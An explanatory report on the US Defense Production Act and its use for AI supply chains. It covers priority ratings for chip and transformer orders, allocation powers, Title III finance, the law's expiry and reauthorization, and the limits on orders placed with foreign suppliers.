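# Emergency Industrial Powers and AI: The Defense Production Act and Similar Laws as Tools of Mobilization

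## The Defense Production Act and the supplies that AI depends on

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the President direct and finance private industry for the national defense. Federal agencies use it to put their orders ahead of a factory's other orders, to divide scarce materials among users, and to pay for production lines that companies would not build in time on their own. Presidents have used the DPA for aluminum during the Korean War, an oil pipeline across Alaska in 1974, ventilators in 2020 and infant formula in 2022. Other laws, in the United States and abroad, let governments take related emergency measures, such as keeping a power plant running or taking over property in return for compensation.

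The Defense Production Act (DPA) matters to artificial intelligence because AI needs a lot of physical equipment. AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose models, need compute, or processing capacity. Most of it comes from specialized AI chips in data centers, which need electrical transformers, power plants and land. Whether the DPA covers any of this depends on how the law defines national defense and, in December 2026, on whether Congress renews it before it expires.

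### From the Korean War to three surviving titles

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, within three months of North Korea's invasion of South Korea. President Harry Truman wanted arms makers to get steel, aluminum and copper ahead of civilian manufacturers. According to Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Truman presented the law as a continuation of the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The law also went well beyond procurement to control prices, wages and credit, which is why Congress's banking committees, rather than its armed services committees, have overseen it ever since.

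| Title | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | The President can require companies to accept defense orders and put them first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. | Active |
| II | The President could requisition private property for the national defense. | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | The President can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production. | Active |
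| IV | The President could set ceilings on prices and wages. | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | The President could intervene in labor disputes and force some settlements. | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | The Federal Reserve could restrict consumer and real estate credit. | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | General provisions define the law's terms, let the government demand information from companies, and allow voluntary agreements among competitors with a defense against antitrust claims. | Active |

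The early program was large, and output rose with it. By Hudson's figures, US aluminum production went from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee, found no apparent use of Title III between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. The Department of Defense had four active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024.

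### What counts as national defense

Almost everything in the DPA depends on how the law defines "national defense". A rated order (a purchase order with a government priority rating), an allocation or a Title III loan must serve that purpose, and the definition has changed greatly since 1950.

The Defense Production Act's original definition of "national defense" covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other department "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", together with military aid under a 1949 act. The current definition lists programs rather than agencies. It covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford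 Act, the federal disaster relief law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

Energy was the first big addition. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress let the President give priority to contracts that would maximize domestic energy supplies, and Richard Nixon used that power to get materials to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. In 1980 Congress added energy programs to the Act's definition of national defense. According to Hudson's chronology, it then added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection and restoration in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a Senate bill, S. 3600, would add housing.

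The definition does not mention computing or data centers, so a government that wanted to use the DPA for them would have to fit them under wording Congress wrote for other things.

The military wording is the easiest to apply to AI. A data center that the Department of Defense builds, or that a contractor builds to run models for the department, is military construction or directly related to it. Most AI capacity, however, is commercial. A developer that sells mainly to businesses and consumers, and also to the department, can point to the military share of its work, but would find it harder to argue that its whole campus is "directly related" to military construction.

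The DPA's energy wording covers the equipment that supplies power to a data center more clearly than the data center itself. Gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines fall under energy production or construction on any reading, but a data center consumes energy, and the statute's wording does not mention consumption. Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that distributes the President's DPA powers, gives the Energy Secretary a say over programs of energy "distribution and use", which could include data centers, but an executive order cannot enlarge the statute it carries out.

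Critical infrastructure is the loosest of the labels but the weakest basis for large-scale construction, because the definition covers only protecting and restoring it. An agency could rely on that wording to get replacement transformers to a data center after a storm. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did something somewhat similar after the hurricanes of 2017, when it placed 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months for work that included housing and the repair of electrical systems. New construction does not fit the definition unless one argues that spare capacity protects the existing system from failure. Title III is broader here, because its loan provisions include providers of critical infrastructure among the eligible borrowers.

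A court may never have to interpret this language closely. Title I refers to what the President "shall deem necessary or appropriate", and under Executive Order 13603 a program qualifies once the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing that it promotes the national defense. To refuse a rated order for AI servers, a company would probably have to persuade judges to second-guess that finding. The Biden administration's use of Title I for infant formula gives some idea of how broadly the government can use this power.

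Critics of the law dislike that elasticity, but they draw different lessons from it. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime statute that has become an all-purpose tool of presidential intervention, which administrations of both parties use to subsidize industries they favor. Hudson, a conservative think tank, also objects to the act's expanding use, for products from solar panels to fire hoses, but because it thinks this wastes a useful law. It wants to keep the act and focus it on the defense industrial base. Agencies have relied on grants and made little use of loans and purchase commitments. Individual companies have gained, but no comprehensive study has shown whether whole sectors have.

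Better targeting would not answer Grabow, who objects to the President choosing industries at all. Hudson's complaint about evidence is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to use the DPA for AI. After 75 years, there is still no complete list of the law's uses or measurement of what they added to national capacity, so a forecast of what the law could do for transformers or chips has to rest on individual cases.

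### Who holds the powers

The statute gives nearly all its powers to "the President", and Presidents have delegated most of them. Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 splits the Title I powers among six Cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Energy has all forms of energy, Agriculture has food, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, and Defense has water. Commerce has everything else, including the chips, memory, servers and construction materials that AI depends on. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls on AI chips, runs the regulation that agencies use most, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS).

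One order often involves two departments. For example, the Secretary of Defense might determine that a military computing program deserves priority, and the Commerce Department's rules would then govern the rating on the servers.

Before the government can provide most Title III aid, the President must make a formal finding, called a presidential determination, that a good is essential to the national defense, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that federal aid is the most practical way to get it. The President cannot delegate that finding, but Executive Order 13603 lets the head of any agency that buys for the national defense carry out the rest of the process. In March 2025, Donald Trump extended that authority to the US International Development Finance Corporation for minerals. The Secretary of Defense manages the DPA Fund, the Treasury account that pays for Title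 III, but does not necessarily decide how other agencies spend from it.

The Energy Department's role has grown in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* says a March executive order gave the department authority to engage directly in contract allocation for energy needs under Title I. That description must be incomplete, because the department has held Title I power over energy itself since 2012. If the order added something, it was probably authority over equipment. The 2012 division of powers assigned manufactured goods, including transformers and turbines, to the Commerce Department. A transfer would let the department responsible for energy policy also decide which orders for that equipment are filled first. In April, Trump issued presidential determinations on grid equipment and several fuels and delegated the Title III purchasing powers for them to the Energy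 Department.

### The sunset clause

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Congress later covered the first gap retroactively.

Agencies placed more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders under the Defense Production Act between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone to government contractors, analyzes how the 2025 lapse affected rated contracts. Existing ones stayed in force because the sunset clause preserves obligations that predate the expiry. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one, but they could arguably still place new rated orders under an umbrella contract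 that already had a rating.

Companies also kept their protection from liability when they delay a commercial customer's order to fill a rated one. Neither that protection nor the authority for voluntary agreements has an expiry date, so a lapse would not by itself prevent AI developers or chipmakers from cooperating under such an agreement.

The extensions since then have been short. *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a stopgap spending act of 12 November, revived the expired sections until 30 January 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act moved the date to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of another stopgap then moved it to 11 December 2026, according to the draft text in *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (ASA, 2026) confirms that the extension stayed in the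 bill that the House cleared by 370 votes to 48, and *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Kristen Smith, 2026) dates the President's signature to 2 September.

On 8 December 2026, the whole DPA was in force but due to expire in three days. Congress had before it both kinds of bill that had recently extended the law. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would fund agencies until 19 March 2027, and *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the annual defense bill. Neither has a division named for the DPA, but either may still extend it, since Public Law 119-37 did so without one.

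Marcia Smith (2026), in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, reported that House leaders wanted a simple stopgap, while the Senate wanted a single package that included the defense bill and a farm bill. The House planned to vote on 9 December, and Reuters' *US House tees up Wednesday vote to extend government funding and avert* (2026) described the outcome as unclear. Unless Congress moves the Act's expiration date again, new ratings and new Title III awards will stop, as they did in October 2025, while existing orders will continue.

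### The DPA Modernization Act

A bipartisan House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would provide a longer extension of the expiring sections, by five years to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

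The provision most obviously relevant to AI concerns Title I. The Research Service reads it as letting the President invoke the priorities power only to address a national emergency that the President has declared, a disaster under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. That would be a real change, since agencies now rate orders every day without an emergency. The text of the bill as introduced, U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), can also be read as changing less. It places the new conditions in section 101(b), which restricts federal control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and follows them with a one-year limit on such control. Ordinary rated orders rest on section 101(a), where the bill only strikes the words "or appropriate", so that a priority would have to be necessary to promote the national defense. If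 this second reading is right, the Department of Defense could go on rating chip orders in peacetime much as before.

Even the stricter reading is easy to satisfy for AI's power supply, because Trump has already declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 and cited it in the April 2026 determination on large-scale energy infrastructure.

The bill would also move decisions away from the President. For Title III purchases and subsidies, a member of the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency body of officials who hold DPA powers, would make the finding that only the President can make now. To guarantee a loan, an agency would need the agreement of the DPA Fund's manager, who is the Secretary of the Treasury in the introduced text. The committee's executive director would take over coordinating Title I.

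The bill would loosen some congressional controls and tighten others. Title III purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall now need an act of Congress unless the President waives the rule. The bill would replace that requirement with notice to Congress above $100 million. It would also remove the President's power to skip notice of large loans during an emergency. The DPA Fund could carry up to $2 billion from one year to the next, instead of $750 million, and the government could not use these powers to bring its stake in a company to 15 percent or more.

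Under one clause of the bill, the President could waive or revise regulations when using the Title III powers, to speed the purchase of "critical technologies" or the permitting of infrastructure needed to produce them. A chip factory might well qualify, depending on whether the bill's definition of critical technologies covers AI chips. A data center is less likely to qualify, because it uses such technology but does not produce it.

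### What AI needs and where it comes from

The DPA has more purchase on some of AI's supplies than on others, largely because of where the factories stand.

| Supply | Main producers | US production |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | US companies such as Nvidia design most of them; TSMC fabricates most of them in Taiwan. | Some, at TSMC's plants in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron, a US company with plants in Asia | Very little |
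| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit | Mostly TSMC and other companies in Taiwan | Little |
| Servers | Contract manufacturers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | Partly, with many imported components |
| Grid equipment, such as transformers and circuit breakers | US and foreign manufacturers | Partly, with heavy imports |
| Power plants | Builders work on site; a few companies, among them GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make the large gas turbines. | Yes for the plants, partly for the turbines |
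| Sites | Landowners, utilities and local permitting authorities | Entirely domestic |

The Defense Production Act is most useful for AI's shortages of power equipment. The Federation of American Scientists points to domestic shortages of transformers and breakers and to overreliance on imports, but American factories make some of this equipment, and the government can use rated orders and Title III purchase commitments with them. The law is harder to apply to chips because a US agency can rate an order at a plant in Arizona but has no comparable power over one in Taiwan.

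The law reserves Title III money for "domestic sources". Since the 2024 defense authorization act, that term has meant companies that do substantially all the work a contract requires in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are not on the list. A company that makes wafers in Arizona but sends them to Taiwan for packaging might fail that test, depending on how the contract defines the work.

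## Priority ratings for chip and equipment orders

A supplier that receives a rated order must accept it and deliver on time, even if other customers wait longer. The supplier still charges its usual price and does not have to expand its factory. Most rated orders probably don't delay other customers, because a supplier has to change its schedule only when it would otherwise miss the delivery date.

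The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS, 15 CFR Part 700) sets the rules for priority ratings. These rules apply to chips, servers and transformers as they do to aircraft parts, but it is much less certain whether they cover AI models.

### Who can issue a rated order

The Commerce Department leaves most ratings to the agencies that do the buying. According to an update of the rules in the Federal Register (2024), five agencies have this authority. Four are Cabinet departments: Defense, Health and Human Services, Energy, and Homeland Security. The fifth is the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. Health and Human Services used ratings for ventilators and vaccines during COVID-19.

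These agencies can rate an order only if it supports an approved program, one for which a Cabinet secretary has already made a written national defense finding. *Schedule I to Part 700* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the programs and gives each a symbol. AI and data centers have no symbol of their own. A military order for servers would probably go under A7, electronic and communications equipment, and a data center on a military base under C2, Department of Defense construction. Power equipment could go under F3, which covers construction, repair and maintenance for domestic energy.

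A privately owned data center is harder to classify. The closest match is H6, private domestic construction, which Commerce has not delegated to any other agency. Using H6 would require Commerce's written authorization and a finding that the project serves the national defense.

DPAS also rests on the Selective Service Act and related statutes, which do not expire with the Defense Production Act. These statutes might let the military keep rating some orders if the Defense Production Act lapses again, although Haynes Boone treated new ratings as unavailable in 2025.

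### How a supplier has to respond

A rated order must have four elements: the priority rating with its program symbol, such as DO-A7; a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count); the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders; and a statement that the order is for national defense use and that the supplier must follow DPAS. If an umbrella contract has no delivery dates, each later purchase order needs one, and that order's rating takes effect when the supplier receives it. A five-year contract for AI servers without delivery dates therefore does not by itself reserve a place in a chipmaker's queue.

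A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order (DO) and 10 for a higher-rated one (DX). If it rejects the order, it must give its reasons in writing. For emergency preparedness orders, the buyer can shorten the response time to as little as 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if one has already struck.

A supplier that cannot meet the requested date for a rated order may not accept that date and must offer the earliest one it can meet. Commitments to unrated customers are no excuse, so a chipmaker that has sold its whole output for the next year still has to make room. It also cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. This can save the buyer a lot of money in a shortage, when commercial buyers may be offering extra for early delivery.

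A supplier can refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, if the order is for something the supplier does not provide, or if the buyer is private and makes the same item.

Another exception matters for AI because several cloud companies design chips for their own data centers. A company can refuse rated orders for an item it produces only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold, whichever is greater. A cloud company that sold a tenth of its chips to outsiders would have to accept rated orders for at least a tenth of its output and could keep the rest. If it rents out computing time on the chips, an agency might rate an order for that service instead.

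After accepting the order, the supplier schedules it for production. If necessary to meet the delivery date, the supplier must divert goods being made for an unrated customer, or even finished goods ready to ship to one. When two orders with the same priority conflict, the one due earlier goes first. If both are due on the same day, the one received first takes precedence. Buyers therefore have a reason to ask for early dates, but the regulation forbids them to use a rating to get goods sooner than they need them.

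### DO and DX ratings

| | DO | DX |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead of | Unrated orders | DO orders and unrated orders |
| Who approves it at the Department of Defense | The agency placing the order | The Secretary of Defense |
| Time to accept or reject | 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Use at the Department of Defense | The vast majority of contracts | Very few programs |

The National Defense Industrial Association's fact sheet *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry* describes DO as the normal rating for military contracts. Military orders for AI servers therefore probably carry a rating already, without any special decision about AI.

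Only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating, and the department keeps a list of the programs that have one (Department of Defense 2022). A Department of Defense (2002) manual sets out a procedure for nominating programs, with a sample justification. In the best-known case, Robert Gates approved a DX rating in 2007 for mine-resistant vehicles that the Army and Marines needed in Iraq. According to the Hudson Institute, the rating put the vehicles' manufacturers first in line for steel and other critical components.

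In its 2024 rule update, Commerce stopped using "DX-A4" as an example in the regulation because that rating, for tanks and other vehicles, was "not currently in use". It replaced it with DX-A2, a more common rating for missiles and space.

An agency that wants AI chips competes mostly with cloud companies and AI developers, whose orders are usually unrated, so a DO rating already puts it ahead of them. A DX rating would help only against DO orders, most of which are military. Its main effect would be to let the AI program take chips, memory or circuit boards meant for radars and aircraft. It could also delay existing DX programs, because all DX orders have equal priority.

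Commerce can also address a single bottleneck with a directive, an official instruction to a company. A directive can take precedence even over a DX order. If one component supplier were holding up a military computing project, a directive to that supplier would disturb far fewer other programs than a DX rating for the whole project.

### An invented example: the queue at a packaging line

Suppose a packaging line in the United States finishes 100,000 AI chips a month and has enough unrated orders to keep it busy for a year. The government then places a DO order for 150,000 chips, with a delivery date the line can meet only by working on nothing else.

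The line makes only the government's chips for the next 1.5 months, which is the size of the rated order divided by monthly output. Every unrated customer waits that much longer. Over twelve months the line still produces 1.2 million chips, with 1.05 million going to unrated customers and 150,000 to the government.

The delivery date matters a lot to the customers near the front of the queue. If the government needs only 25,000 chips a month for six months, the production line can still make 75,000 a month for everyone else.

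| Unrated customer's original delivery | If the rated chips all come first | If the line delivers 25,000 rated chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1.5 | Month 3 | Month 2 |
| Month 3 | Month 4.5 | Month 4 |
| Month 4.5 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Month 6 | Month 7.5 | Month 7.5 |

Customers further back lose 1.5 months either way, but a company that planned to open a data center in month three would be one month late instead of 1.5.

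Suppose a DX order for 50,000 chips arrives just after the line has accepted the original DO order, and both are urgent. The DX order goes first. The DO customer waits an extra half month, and the unrated customers are now two months behind. A second DO order could not have delayed the first, because the supplier may not accept a DO order for a date that would interfere with a rated order it has already accepted. If rated orders filled most of the line, the ratings would do little to determine which orders go first, as happened in the Second World War when agencies issued too many high ratings.

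The example assumes a full order book. If the line had spare capacity, it could fill the rated order without delaying other customers, but then the order would hardly need a rating.

Eric Chewning, a former defense official who oversaw matters related to the Act, asked in Hudson's report whether the government is expanding capacity or only "reshuffling the deck chairs". A rating on its own mostly changes who gets the existing supply. A rated customer pays no more than an unrated one, so the order gives the packager no special reason to build a second line. The government can still want this result if it values 150,000 chips in a military data center more than the same chips in a commercial one.

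### Memory, substrates and transformers

A supplier with a rated order must put the same rating on its orders for whatever it needs to fill that order, and its suppliers must do the same. In the regulation's example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must use DO-A3 when it buys semiconductors for that system.

If each AI chip in the invented case needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the packager must place rated orders for 1.2 million stacks. If the stacks will not arrive in time, it must use its own inventory, including memory it bought for unrated customers. It can replace that stock with a rated order placed within 90 days, but only a DO order, even if the original order was DX.

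A memory shortage can also lengthen the queue. If the packager can get enough memory for only 80,000 chips a month, filling the government's order takes almost 1.9 months instead of 1.5, and every customer behind it waits that much longer. A rating at the packaging line cannot fix this unless the memory maker also has to honor it, and a plant in South Korea does not have to. Substrates, the small, dense circuit boards under the chips, present the same problem because they come mostly from Asia.

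Transformers are not part of a chip, so a rated chip order does not cover them. They need a separate rated order, such as one for building a data center or substation. The transformer manufacturer then passes the rating on to its suppliers of steel and components, but it cannot use the rating to buy raw copper unless Commerce authorizes the specific order through an official action. The same restriction applies to a few other materials, including crushed stone and the sand and gravel used in a data center's concrete.

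The most important limit on using ratings to increase supply concerns production equipment. A company with a rated order can use the rating to buy materials, packaging, services, and the repair parts and operating supplies its factory needs to fill the order. It needs specific permission to use the rating for new production machines or a factory extension. The packager in the example could get spare parts for its existing machines sooner, but it would have to apply to use the rating for another machine.

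### When a cloud provider can use a rating

A private company can normally place a rated order only if it has received one or has explicit permission. Whether a cloud provider that works for the government can place rated orders therefore depends largely on what the government is buying.

If the Department of Defense orders a new data center and rates the contract, the provider has to rate its orders for the transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment that become part of the building. If the department only rents computing capacity in a data center that the provider owns, the servers remain the provider's own equipment. eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, the online text of the rules as of August 2026, lists computers "when not used as production items", production equipment and plant expansion as needing special permission. The provider would probably have to apply for that permission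 before rating its chip orders for the site.

A government contract also does not give priority to the chips a provider buys for its commercial business. If a provider orders 60,000 chips and needs 10,000 of them for the military, it can put all of them on one purchase order, but it has to identify the rated quantity separately, and the supplier gives preference only to those 10,000. If the military later needs fewer, the provider must cancel the rating on the excess. Since one AI chip is much like another, Commerce would have to rely on audits to check that the provider did not use rated chips for commercial customers.

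A company without rating authority can request it from Commerce on Form BIS-999 if it cannot otherwise ensure timely delivery. The request has to support an approved program. If none fits, the company can first ask the Department of Defense, the Energy Department or the Federal Emergency Management Agency to determine that its project qualifies. A utility building a substation for a data center would ask the Energy Department.

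Levin notes that the government can also prioritize a contract between two private parties. An agency that made the required findings could prioritize a commercial developer's order for transformers, much as Richard Nixon helped the builders of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline.

Companies can get a rating before they have a government contract. This could be useful for equipment such as large transformers, which buyers may need to order well before construction starts. The company needs a sponsoring agency, and Commerce considers how likely the contract is, how long the item takes to make, and how the rating would affect suppliers and other programs. If the company doesn't get the contract, it must cancel the ratings and bear any cancellation costs.

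### Help with delays, penalties and liability

A company that cannot get delivery on a rated order can ask for special priorities assistance. The request goes first to the agency behind the order, which can pass it to the Commerce Department. Officials can help find a supplier, settle a conflict between rated orders, or authorize a rating for something the rules do not normally cover. The applicant has to show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem. Officials may refuse to help a company seeking a lower price or an advantage over its competitors, which would be a concern if several AI developers were asking for the same chips.

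A supplier can also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception if it thinks a customer is mixing rated and unrated quantities improperly, or in a way that causes the supplier exceptional hardship.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for Title I, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces criminal penalties of up to $10,000 in fines, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is less than the price of a single high-end AI chip. Prison is presumably a stronger deterrent to an executive. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply.

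Under the compliance rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce can investigate possible violations by demanding documents, subpoenaing witnesses, and inspecting a company's property. If it finds an inadvertent mistake, it can tell the company how to correct it. If the company then does nothing, Commerce may treat the mistake as a willful violation.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects suppliers against lawsuits from delayed customers. As Haynes Boone quotes it, the section rules out damages and penalties for conduct "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the law. In the packaging example, it would cover the 1.5 months that the line spent on the government's chips, but not a further month lost to a breakdown. Separating the two delays could be difficult in a real dispute, especially if several rated orders had passed through the line.

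If a cloud company opens a data center two months late because its supplier had to fill government orders first, it cannot recover its losses from the supplier. It may also still owe computing capacity to its own customers. The wording of section 707 is less clear about whether it also excuses the cloud company, whose delay is an indirect result of the supplier's compliance.

### Orders that cross a border

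According to the eCFR, priority ratings "have no legal authority outside of the United States". TSMC's factories in Taiwan and SK Hynix's memory plants in South Korea are therefore not bound by the rating on an American order, though they may honor it to keep a customer happy.

A rated order could affect American companies' sales of chips made abroad. As the regulation is worded, an order placed with Nvidia, for example, could move the government ahead of Nvidia's other customers, because a supplier has to divert even finished goods to fill rated orders. The government could therefore get a larger share of the chips Nvidia receives, although the order could not move Nvidia ahead of TSMC's other clients in Taiwan. The same probably applies to Micron, even for memory made at its Asian plants.

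The Department of Defense has security of supply arrangements with other governments, under which it can ask companies in those countries to give its orders priority. The regulation lists 16 partners, including South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore, but not Taiwan. Canada has a separate and closer arrangement. The regulation refers readers to a Department of Defense website for the current list, which may include later additions.

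None of these arrangements lets the United States compel a foreign company. The regulation describes the help as informal, both in Canada and elsewhere, and the department can only "request" priority delivery. Individual agreements between governments may contain firmer promises, but even with a promise from South Korea, making SK Hynix delay another customer would take an order under Korean law or the company's consent.

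The arrangements are also narrower than the domestic system because they cover only Department of Defense contracts, subcontracts and orders. The Energy Department could not use them to get transformers from a Korean manufacturer for a civilian power project. An AI developer could benefit only as a contractor or supplier on military work.

In return, the United States can offer foreign companies priority with American suppliers. The companies can apply through the Department of Defense for ratings on the goods they buy. A Korean memory maker filling a Pentagon order might ask for priority on American chipmaking tools, although production equipment would need specific permission. If memory was the bottleneck, delivering those tools faster could increase American supply more than another rating on packaging orders.

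American factories only partly close the gap in 2026. TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona has to accept rated orders, but it can refuse one for a chip it does not make there. The United States also has little advanced packaging, so an agency can use a rating to get its wafers made first in Arizona but may then have to ask a packaging company in Taiwan to expedite them, which the company has no duty to do.

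## Allocating scarce materials by government order

A priority rating moves an order forward in a supplier's queue, but other customers still get their goods eventually. Under an allocation, the government decides who may have the goods at all, and how much. On the hypothetical packaging line that finishes 100,000 AI chips a month, a single rated order for 150,000 chips makes commercial customers wait a month and a half. If the government instead used an allocation to reserve 30,000 chips a month for itself for a year, commercial customers would share the remaining 70,000 a month, however early they had ordered.

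The government rarely uses its power to allocate scarce materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) states that the bureau had taken no allocation action in decades. *For Domestic Use Only* (2020), an alert from the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the United States had not invoked the power since the end of the Cold War.

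The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) revived the allocation power in April 2020. *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) reserved certain masks and other protective equipment for domestic use. When an exporter tried to ship them abroad, FEMA could buy the shipment with a rated order, return it to the domestic market, or allow the export. The rule expired in July 2021. The most recent use of the power appears to be an Energy Department order of March 2026 to an oil company in California.

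### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* gives the Commerce Department three types of allocation order.

| Order | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve goods or capacity for rated orders that it has not yet received | A memory maker keeps a tenth of next quarter's high-bandwidth memory free for military orders. |
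| Directive | Makes a company do something or stop doing it | A memory maker switches a production line from high-bandwidth memory to the ordinary memory that carmakers use. |
| Allotment | Sets the most that a specific defense use may receive | Military data centers may take up to 20,000 AI chips in a quarter, and an Energy Department laboratory up to 5,000. |

A set-aside is useful when the government knows it will need chips but has not yet signed the contracts. If the contracts come late, the reserved capacity may sit idle during a shortage. The regulation defines an allotment as covering only uses that promote the national defense, so Commerce would probably need a directive to limit how many chips a commercial AI developer buys.

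A company can refuse a rated order on several grounds, but it has to accept an allocation order. If it cannot comply in full, it must notify Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can. It may not raise its prices for the allocated goods. Commerce can address an order to one company or bind a class of companies by publishing the order in the Federal Register. Each order must have a start and end date.

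Before using the power, Commerce has to write a plan that lists the goods and their sources, the share of output for each purpose, and the likely effect on civilian buyers. It may allocate only if ratings cannot secure enough for the national defense, or if using them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to normal supply. It may not ration goods at the retail level or make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Micron could reasonably object that its share was disproportionate if an order took a large part of its memory output while its Korean competitors kept selling from factories outside the government's reach.

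When the government allocates a material, small businesses are entitled, as far as practicable, to their usual share of it, with special consideration for new firms. An AI startup could invoke this rule, although its past purchases would be a poor guide to its current needs.

### Controlling a civilian market

The government must meet a stricter test to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code) requires the President to find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense. The President must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". This limit took its present form in 1953, when Congress ended most controls on civilian goods.

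The hardship finding requires that the hardship come from meeting defense needs by means other than allocation, for example by rating so many orders that ordinary customers get nothing for months. In that case, allocation is a way to spread the loss more evenly. A shortage that hurts civilian buyers is not enough by itself to support the finding.

AI chips would probably meet the scarcity requirement but not the hardship requirement. Commercial companies buy most of them, and if the military wanted 5 percent of the supply, the Commerce Department would struggle to explain why ordinary priority ratings were not enough. The case for allocation would be much stronger if defense agencies wanted half. The President could also try to count commercial AI capacity as a defense need, but the definition of national defense only weakly supports that.

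There is more evidence of hardship for high-bandwidth memory, but much of it concerns ordinary memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) links AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory to shortages across industries. An industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action in June, and *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reported that prices could rise in the automotive, medical and telecommunications sectors. But carmakers mostly need ordinary memory, which is scarce partly because manufacturers have moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory. A finding about memory chips in general would fit their situation better. Even then, the shortage comes mainly from commercial AI demand, and the statutory test concerns defense demand.

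SEMI, a semiconductor industry group, warned the administration that steering prices or production would make the shortage worse. It wants the government to let companies keep signing long-term supply contracts and to extend tax breaks for US production, according to *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* (Constantin, 2026). The DPA does not allow price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution, but it does allow directives about production. SEMI has a point about those directives, even if chipmakers also profit from high prices, because a company that expects to lose control of its output in the next shortage has less reason to build a new factory.

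The section 101(b) test is almost circular for transformers, because the Act defines national defense to include energy production and construction, and many of the transformers that utilities buy therefore already serve a defense purpose. The civilian buyers whom the section protects would largely be the owners of factories, offices and data centers.

A determined President could probably overcome these difficulties. In March 2020, Trump made the findings for COVID-19 in one sentence of an executive order. It covered "health and medical resources" as a class and named ventilators and protective equipment as examples. The statute doesn't require a longer explanation for chips. H.R. 7688 would limit such control to a year, with an extension of up to 180 days.

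Computing time may have less protection than chips because section 101(b) refers only to materials. But in its 2014 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security interpreted the section's test as applying to services too.

### The separate test for energy

Section 101(c) lets the President allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. These resources must be scarce, critical and essential to producing, transporting or conserving energy, or to building or maintaining energy facilities. The President must also find that this work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order. The President does not have to find civilian hardship, because the subsection applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act.

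A transformer for a power plant or a grid substation fits this test well, but one that only feeds a data center does not, because it helps consume energy rather than supply it. If a utility and a data center wanted the same model, an order under section 101(c) could therefore take it from the data center. A data center developer building its own gas plant would have a better claim, at least to the plant's equipment.

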